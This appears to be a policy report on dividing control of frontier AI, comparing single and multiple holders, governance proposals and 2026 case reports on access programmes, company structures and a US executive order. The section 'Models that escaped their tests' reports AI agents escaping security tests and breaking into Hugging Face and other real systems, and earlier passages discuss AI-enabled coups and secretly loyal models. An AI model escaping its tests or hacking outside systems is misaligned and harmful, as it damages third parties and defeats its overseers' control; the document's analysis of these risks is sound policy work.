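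Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) objects that checks inside a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can match people at almost any kind of mental work) are only a policy, which the people in charge can reverse. It argues that companies with rivals, by contrast, have to keep offering good models to the public to survive. *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from Forethought, adds that nobody outside a project with a long lead would know enough to audit it. The project could audit itself, but the AI systems it used for the audit might have secret loyalties too.

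These replies work better for technical checks than for legal ones. A judge can rule that an order is illegal without a rival model, though somebody still has to enforce the ruling.

Even if all three claims are right, it does not follow that everyone should have access to everything. Forethought itself would share different abilities with different groups:

- The public should usually get AI that is good at strategy and general office work.
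- People who secure critical systems should get hacking ability before anyone else.
- A company's employees and auditors should have access to its best AI for doing AI research.
- Several government bodies should oversee AI for weapons development, and few others should have it.

### Five holders and two kinds of harm

Suppose five organisations each hold a frontier model, and each has a 10% chance of misusing it. The danger depends on how many of them would have to misuse their models for the harm to happen.

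When five holders each have their own model, some harms require all five to fail. Seizing control of a country may be one of these, if a single honest holder can use its model to expose or stop the attempt. If each holder has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

Other harms require only one failure. If one holder uses its model to create and release a deadly virus, the other four cannot undo the release. The probability that at least one of the five does this is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 0.41.

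| | Harm that needs every holder to fail | Harm that any one holder can cause |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Two holders | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Five holders | 0.00001 | 0.41 |
| Fifty holders | almost 0 | 0.995 |
| Five holders with a 2% chance of a shared failure | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Replacing one holder with five therefore makes the takeover 10,000 times less likely and the virus about four times more likely.

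These figures assume that one holder's failure does not make another's more likely. That assumption could be wrong if, for example, five companies in one country all obeyed the same illegal order, or a war frightened them all into dropping their safeguards. Forethought gives a subtler example, in which an army buys from several suppliers that all use one project's AI to design their products. That project could then subvert every one of them.

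The last row of the table keeps each holder's overall risk at 10 per cent but includes a 2 per cent chance of something that makes all five fail together. This raises the probability of a takeover from one in 100,000 to one in 50, which makes five holders only five times safer than one against a takeover.

Whether five holders are better than one also depends on how bad each harm would be. Moving from one to five lowers the probability of a takeover by about 0.1 and raises that of a virus by about 0.31, so it reduces the expected damage only if a takeover would be more than about three times as bad. The ratio stays close to three with the shared failure included. (It would change if a holder were more likely to attempt one kind of misuse than the other, which seems probable.)

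Moving from five independent holders to fifty is much harder to justify on these grounds. The risk of a takeover is already tiny with five, so adding more holders barely reduces it, while making the virus almost certain. Distrust of a single holder is a good reason to have several, but people who want to give everyone access need a further argument.

### Whether one bad actor could do irreparable harm

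The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument against wide access in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Bostrom argues that if people had been able to make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials, someone among the millions able to do it would have made one.

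In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom concludes that a world with a technology that makes mass destruction easy would need extremely effective policing and strong global governance to survive. He also recognises that a sole holder of these powers could more easily impose tyranny. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, applied similar reasoning to AI companies when he told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

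In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse instead of relying on keeping models out of the wrong hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email often cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. They also think restrictions on who may have a model are hard to enforce and make everyone depend on a few suppliers, whose failures then affect all of society.

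In this calculation, defences would have to stop about 98 out of 100 attempts to keep the risk from fifty holders about the same as the risk from a single holder who faces no defences. Each of the fifty would then have a 0.002 probability of doing harm, and the probability that at least one succeeds would be just under 0.1. If the defences stopped only half of the attempts, that probability would be 0.92.

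If defences were equally good either way, leaving a model with a single holder would be safer than spreading access widely. Supporters of wide access can reply that defences would be weaker under a single holder, because defenders need good models too. This reply is strong for hacking, where a model that finds a flaw also helps the software's owner fix it, sometimes within days. It is weaker for disease, because vaccinating billions of people takes far longer than updating software.

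Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, an approach he calls d/acc, for defensive or decentralised acceleration. In *My techno-optimism* he is encouraged that people used newer technology to tackle smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which older technology had caused. But those problems built up over years, and an engineered virus might not give people as much time to respond.

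Buterin seems to take this worry seriously. Jaupi's *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* reports that he later proposed a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing. To enforce it, somebody would need power over data centres around the world, which is in tension with Buterin's distrust of central power.

Giving defenders access first is a partial compromise. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that any given AI ability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year or so. Those with early access therefore see what many others will soon have, and defenders can use the delay to prepare. The length of the delay depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up. However, whoever decides who counts as a defender can favour friends.

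### One Western project or several

Governments also face the choice between one holder and five when they consider merging AI companies into a national project. In 2024, Forethought compared the two options on racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single Western project would have no Western rival to race, but its own teams might still compete, and regulation could also slow companies that remain separate. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to appear responsible. The earlier example, in which Alder and its rival both cut their testing short, leaves out these benefits.

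Pooling the West's chips might also lengthen its lead over China, and a country with a long lead can pause without falling behind. But China might centralise in response, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A government that had set up the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the state's best security. It would also be a more tempting target, and a government could protect several companies. Forethought could not tell whether a single project would make theft more or less likely overall.

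It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. With no rivals, it would face fewer outsiders with the skill to expose wrongdoing and have less reason to sell its best models to anyone else. It would probably also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, because the White House would have to divide its attention among them.

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It lists several ways this could be wrong, including that only a central project might be able to keep its weights safe. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) below 10 per cent, which is lower than many others in the field estimate.

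Someone with a higher estimate of the chance that an AI system will be uncontrollable should give more weight to Bostrom's urn analogy. Each additional project is another draw from the urn, and one uncontrollable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. In that case, a bureaucratic project's slowness would be an advantage.

Forethought also suggests restraining a leading company without merging it with its rivals, by requiring it either to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best or to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Selling weights gives more people or organizations copies, which increases the risk of harm that a single holder can cause, whereas offering access keeps the weights in one place.

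### A government agency and outside auditors

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, wants to divide the checking of AI models among several organisations. Companies would test their own models, and outside auditors would check them. A technically skilled government agency would question companies closely about what they were building and how they managed the risks. Legal liability would give companies a reason to take their answers seriously.

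Toner would also rely less on checking models at release, partly because of the rush to launch and partly because a model can leak or cause harm inside the company before then. She told Axios it would be better to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a weaker agency. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes, not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release its model without penalty. OpenAI wants the centre to have more money, staff and computing power, but a Congress that disliked its work could leave it with too few staff to finish evaluations on time.

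The same blueprint would require regular assessments by outside organisations certified by the centre, including assessments of models that companies use only internally. This partly addresses Toner's concern about unreleased models. But auditors depend on what a company lets them see, and a company that chooses its own auditor can seek a lenient one. An agency with expert staff is better able to notice a poor audit, though the industry could still capture the agency.

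Both designs do more to restrain a careless company than to restrain a government that wants to misuse a model. Under OpenAI's plan, the head of the centre would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member, so a president could press for lenient treatment of an ally. Forethought would reduce this risk by sharing information about AI capabilities and their use with legislators from every major party, who have more reason to object.

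### Competing private regulators

Ball's framework relies on several regulators instead of one. The government would authorise and supervise private bodies that certify AI developers. If a developer chose to join one of these bodies and met its standards, victims could not sue the developer for harm that its customers caused by misusing its models.

If the government authorised private bodies to regulate AI developers, those bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so the country could try several approaches at once. They would assess whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update models so often that a certificate for one could soon be out of date. A president who wanted to punish a company would have to work through a regulator that the White House did not run, though the government could threaten to withdraw that regulator's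 authorisation.

Alder could choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but the government would still need enough expertise to recognise a lax regulator and would have to act quickly. But Ball's case for private regulators rests partly on doubts that traditional regulation can keep up.

Joining is voluntary, so a careless company could stay out and accept the risk of lawsuits. That risk should worry it when the likely damage is modest, but much less when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. For companies that do join, the protection removes a victim's right to sue the developer, one of the few checks that neither the industry nor the White House controls. In its blueprint, OpenAI opposes blanket protections from liability, even though it would benefit from them. Ball's protection is narrower because it covers only misuse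 by customers.

### Publicly built models

*Build AI by the People, for the People* proposes that the US government fund and direct its own AI models. The government would not need to own chip factories or data centres, because the most important decisions are about how to design and train the model. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, Schneier describes a public model as a counterbalance to private ones and compares it to the postal service. Private companies would have to match it on price, quality and ethical standards. Schneier and Nathan Sanders have since gone further and proposed full nationalisation.

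If the government offered a public model, a researcher refused access by either Alder or the government could turn to the other. This choice is useful only if the public model is nearly as good as the private ones, and keeping up is expensive. According to the essay, the computing needed to train a leading model cost upwards of $100 million. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected the cost to reach billions and then tens of billions of dollars, which Congress would have to keep providing.

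The essay accepts that a public laboratory might innovate more slowly and that the government is not a perfect guardian of people's data, but considers wider access worth these drawbacks. A harder problem is that the government would be regulating competitors of its own model. It could delay a private rival on safety grounds and gain customers as a result, much as a government with shares in one AI company might regulate that company leniently.

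### Joint control by several democracies

Under Amodei's suggestion of joint governance, the five countries would share one model and decide together how to use it, instead of each having its own. If all five must approve each use, and each independently has a 0.1 probability of supporting a bad one, the probability of misuse is 0.00001. This applies to both the virus and the takeover, because no country can act alone.

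The drawback of requiring all five countries to agree is deadlock. If each country also has a 0.1 probability of wrongly refusing a good use, at least one of them will block it 41 per cent of the time. A majority vote works better here because at least three countries would have to make the same mistake, which has a probability of about 0.009 for both bad approvals and wrong refusals.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how governments might develop AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, which its author calls a work in progress, tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable. In a Forethought podcast, Rose Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse discuss the possibility of modelling the project on Intelsat, the consortium through which governments shared communications satellites. This approach would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure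 rather than as a weapon or a scientific experiment.

Votes among a coalition's members protect a model only while every member respects the results. The servers have to be in some country, and its government could send soldiers to the data centre after losing a vote. Splitting the equipment between several countries would help if none of them could run the model without the others. Members may also make the same mistakes, since allies often share intelligence and could all act on the same false report. If a US-led coalition gave the United States most of the votes, the other members would add very little protection.

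### A single allied project

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies run a joint project with private companies, and that this project eventually take over the largest training runs. To support it, national regulators would check any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and an international agency would check the regulators, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.

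The threat of losing chips is credible because so few companies make them. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would be much less effective if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

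Belfield thinks an allied project could be more legitimate, more secure and less open to misuse than projects run by technology giants or individual states. In its later stages, however, it would absorb the remaining projects. The allies would then have no rivals who could expose the project's mistakes, and would have to rely on its internal rules.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests such rules for a project under direct US government control, without taking a position on whether to create one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. Either engineers or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and staff could object anonymously through a representative.

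Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on CRITIC, which the United States set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast warning achieves little if its recipient is the one misusing the project, and the recipients would include executive branch officials.

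Forethought doubts that a central project would respect the checks on it once it had enormous power, so it suggests limiting the project to initial training and safety tests. The project would then share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Customers would have a choice of suppliers, though the project would still have the strongest model before anyone else. Because the companies would all build on the same model, a secret loyalty in it could reach them all at once.

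## Case reports: companies deciding who gets access

Most proposals for dividing control depend on institutions that don't exist yet. Meanwhile, companies have been deciding for themselves who may use their models. In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Instead of releasing it to the public, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

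### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

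By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. It wanted organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new organisations also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Many came from industries mostly missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare.

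Choosing partners by how many people an attack would hurt is sensible, and a public agency would probably use a similar rule. But outsiders cannot check the estimates, because Anthropic made them itself and described the new group by industry without naming the companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were launch partners and are also investors in Anthropic, and the first three sell access to Mythos through their clouds. Any list of companies with critical software would include these four, so their selection is not evidence of favouritism. Favouritism would be much harder to detect if Anthropic were choosing between two water companies.

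Some omissions are odd. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, still lacked access to the model in late April, even though other government agencies were using it. Continental Europe also missed out, and the eight cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted there felt excluded, according to Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic’s Spooky AI Party*. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, while nobody would confirm whether the EU's AI Office had access.

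CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* offers two explanations for the exclusion: a closed preview may keep a model outside the EU's AI Act, which carries fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and Washington no longer fully trusts its European allies. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* adds that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. This does not show that Anthropic restricted access to avoid the Act. CPO Magazine reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, joined with the June group.

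Anthropic published its criteria and reasons, but neither of its announcements offers a rejected organisation any way to appeal. Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that the company warned a handpicked group of businesses and excluded workers and watchdogs. In a letter quoted in Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, Congressman Josh Gottheimer argued that no contract should stop an organisation with access from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

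Anthropic's assessment of the danger holds up fairly well. The British institute found that Mythos was a significant advance on earlier models, though it could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice.

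The timing of the next release is more puzzling. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have finished adequate safeguards that week, or it may have lowered its standard because rivals were close behind. Outsiders could not tell which, and the government issued its suspension order three days after the release.

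Anthropic can still admit an organisation that it wrongly left out, but the organisation loses time to prepare while it waits. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need the best defensive tools. By June it had admitted about 200. CEPS (2026) points out that one company's restraint works only until someone else builds an equivalent model, so the value of the head start depends on how fast the partners repair the flaws they find. Anthropic considers checking and repairing those flaws the slow part of the process.

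*Can Glasswing Stop the AI Backlash?* still rates the programme as the most robust attempt so far at self-governance for frontier models, which seems fair. It also traces the public's unease to a sense that AI companies are taking over decisions that belong to elected governments, and running Glasswing well does nothing to remove that sense.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

Anthropic picked organisations by how much depends on their software. OpenAI puts more weight on who the applicant is and what the work is for. In April it released a security model called GPT-5.4 Cyber with identity checks similar to a bank's, according to CyberScoop. It later offered approved defenders more through a programme called Daybreak.

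Approval mostly changes what the model agrees to do. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* compares responses to a request to demonstrate a known software flaw. The ordinary model refuses or flags the request and tells the user where to apply for approval, while an approved user gets help.

The difference in ability is smaller. On CyberGym, a test of security skills, the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world*. The ordinary model therefore already has most of the ability, and OpenAI restricts access to it largely through refusals. OpenAI can lift or restore these refusals for one person in moments, but anyone who gets around them can use that ability without OpenAI's approval.

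OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company divided approved defenders into two tiers in August. OpenAI has also promised essential services, including state and local governments, $1 billion of subsidised access over six months. A small town could benefit from this, though it would never qualify for a list of organisations whose failure could hurt 100 million people.

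The subsidy may also win customers. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were offering their own models to organisations that wanted Mythos but could not get it, such as European banks. Here the profit motive widened access, because a bank that Anthropic had turned away could turn to a competitor.

OpenAI kept part of this approach for its next big model, Astra. On 1 September it announced that it would release Astra widely but initially limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that Astra crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which the company had set itself.

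### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when, and they kept their methods secret.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described new attacks on two cryptographic methods in detail. Neither attack threatened any system in use. Both decisions are consistent with a rule of publishing when nobody is exposed and withholding when many people are. The rule is reasonable because a company can release withheld details later but can't undo publication.

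The secrecy makes the companies' conduct hard to judge. They wrote that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so the public cannot check. Both companies are moving their own systems to safer standards by the first half of 2027, and they could begin planning before their customers knew there was a reason to. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, did agree that the discovery was real and posed no immediate threat, The Record reported.

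The National Security Agency, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Both companies appear to be continuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may well be right, but a company could use the same argument against almost any request to stop research.

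### Models that escaped their tests

Even a company that chooses its users carefully can lose control of a model before any of them has access to it. In July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a security test and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR later estimated that about 700 agents took part.

OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. According to Basu (2026), The New York Times revealed a month later that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

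Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, but also judged that the models had behaved badly by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered outside companies' systems. By the end of September, AI companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

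Glasswing and Daybreak could not have prevented these incidents, because they control customers' access and the harm happened during testing. The incidents count heavily against the companies as custodians, because custody must include containing a model as well as guarding its weights. They also slightly weaken the companies' claim to expertise, because the people who knew most about the models' dangerous abilities were the ones testing them.

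OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model needs a review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. Nautilus reported that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The eleven-day pause was short and came two months after the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI gave up research time in a close race.

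### Who can overrule whom

Whether a company will stop again depends partly on who can overrule its executives, and more money will soon be at stake. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, according to leaked figures cited in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Basu reports that the same leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

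Ordinary shareholders have almost no control under the structure described in Anthropic's public filing of 26 October, Fortune reported. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold a single share through their own company, and it carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost every other matter.

An investor who wants faster releases therefore cannot force them by vote. The trustees can choose directors who will stand up to the chief executive. The founders cannot outvote the trustees on those seats, though they can outvote everyone else on nearly all other matters. The founders lose this control if the number of them in their holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

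This protects the company from impatient investors much better than it protects the public from the founders. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which weakens their personal profit motive but not their voting power. If the founders and trustees agreed on a reckless release, no shareholder could stop them.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the business's directors. A safety committee of the foundation can stop a release. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. But nearly all the same people sat on both boards, so the directors were largely overseeing themselves.

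OpenAI's history shows the risk of relying on a board's legal powers. In November 2023 its nonprofit board used its legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. The board could not run the company without them, and within five days it had agreed to take Altman back.

### Scorecards

Several groups have scored AI companies on a common set of questions, which allows comparisons that individual cases do not. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores 13 companies on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them, giving one point for each of 100 indicators a company satisfies. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company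 Midjourney scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the test, which in 2025 used new indicators and included companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time. The large American developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little to gain from a high one. If so, concern for reputation gives companies a reason to aim only for average openness.

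The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that tries to grade companies on safety. For the winter 2025 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators, and independent experts then graded eight companies in six areas. The numbers below use the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
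| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.64) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.10) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C− (1.76) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | D (1.23) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D (1.06) |

In the summer edition, no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from the very advanced AI it hoped to build. The grades depend on the panel's opinions and on what companies make public. They were also poor predictors of trouble, since Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best grades and both had models break out of tests in 2026. The two companies may have had more accidents than xAI because they ran more dangerous tests, or they may have told people more.

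In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether companies had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed up first in 2023, and eight more followed that year (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The researchers turned the eight commitments into a scoring guide and used it to rate 16 companies on their public record. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only just over half.

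The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that a company published nothing that earned a point. It might still have excellent security that it prefers not to describe. But even if a company keeps its promises, they give the public very little assurance when nobody can check them.

### The "morally binding" pact

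The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the September accord with President Trump, who described it as "morally binding". Its four layers of internal and outside checks are sensible, but its wording commits the companies to very little.

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin compared the accord with the binding security agreements he used to negotiate with companies for the US Treasury. The law required those agreements to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers, and they firmly promise only to meet regularly to set standards. Martin finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments, and companies could show that they had kept only about half of those.

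A company that adopts the four layers can still be lenient with itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky, quoted by Nautilus, points out that it also leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. According to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, the accord has no stated penalty for companies that ignore it. Congressman Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

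The accord's reach is also narrow. Microsoft and Amazon both run major clouds, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The four layers also do not cover who may use a model or how a rejected customer could appeal, so a company could follow the accord and still give access only to its friends.

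Even the promise to meet carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The firm also notes that the accord leaves open turning the four layers into law later. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start", and the accord's value probably depends on whether laws like these follow.

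### The companies' best defence

Companies know their models better than anyone else. Anthropic recognised what Mythos could do, organised its first users and had them repairing software before most governments had seen the model. The companies found the cryptographic weaknesses because they looked for them. A public agency would need to hire similar experts or rely on the companies to explain the models.

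Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in Glasswing in two months, and OpenAI could pause its training without waiting for a new law. But a company can decide just as quickly to carry on, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did when they brushed aside the warnings.

Townhall's *President Trump Just Secured a Major AI Safety Accord* (2026) argues that the market will enforce the accord, because a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits and the loss of customers and investors. Altman gave this some support when he said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident safety decisions. But Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Investors do not seem to have been very worried two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

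Lawsuits may do more. Trump's adviser David Sacks argues that the law already punishes companies that neglect security. On the day of the accord, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and California followed in November. Safety advocates reply that the law applies only after harm has been done. The threat of damages should still encourage companies to take care beforehand, as long as they could afford to pay.

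Martin judges the whole defence by financial returns. He expects companies to move money and staff into safety only when the next dollar spent there earns as much as a dollar spent on making models more capable. Reputation and liability both raise the return on safety, but nobody has shown that they raise it to that level.

### What companies choose to disclose

Most of these cases come from the companies' own announcements, which can make the companies look better than the full evidence would. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR tentatively agreed, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

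Gaps in the public record also make it hard to judge whether companies grant access fairly. Anthropic publicised organisations that it admitted to Glasswing, but it has no public list of those it turned away. A study of favouritism would need both lists and the reason for each decision. Comparing companies is just as hard, because a company that reports four break-ins may be either more careless or more honest than one that reports none.

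## Case reports: governments deciding who gets access

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves chose the first users of their best hacking models. The US government claimed a role in these choices on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

### The June order

The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to design classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

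The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets the model. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The order also aims to widen access by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of these organizations would have been large enough to be on Anthropic's list.

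The section on frontier models ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or advance clearance of new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, so officials can still use powers they hold under other laws. Ten days later they used export controls to force a model off the market.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one earlier draft would have made the review compulsory and another would have given the government 90 days. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the cut to 30 days followed lobbying. Stigler's theory predicts this kind of influence, although a shorter review also gets the model to defenders sooner.

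Lawyers doubted that the framework would remain voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, noted that developers may not know beforehand whether a model crosses a classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned that companies that opt out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

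The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. This wording is routine in executive orders, but it means a hospital that is denied trusted-partner status could not sue under the order to find out why.

Early access also gives the government something to guard. The order calls for protections against hackers and disloyal insiders, but it does not specify whether agencies will receive a model's weights or only use the model remotely on the developer's servers. Remote use would be safer because it would not create a second copy of the weights that could be stolen.

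### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government's first major intervention came before the framework existed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the company's earlier statement supply most of the dates:

- 9 June: Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer.
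- 12 June, 5.21 pm in Washington: Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
- 26 June: The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of American organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
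- 30 June: The government lifted the export controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 became available again around the world.

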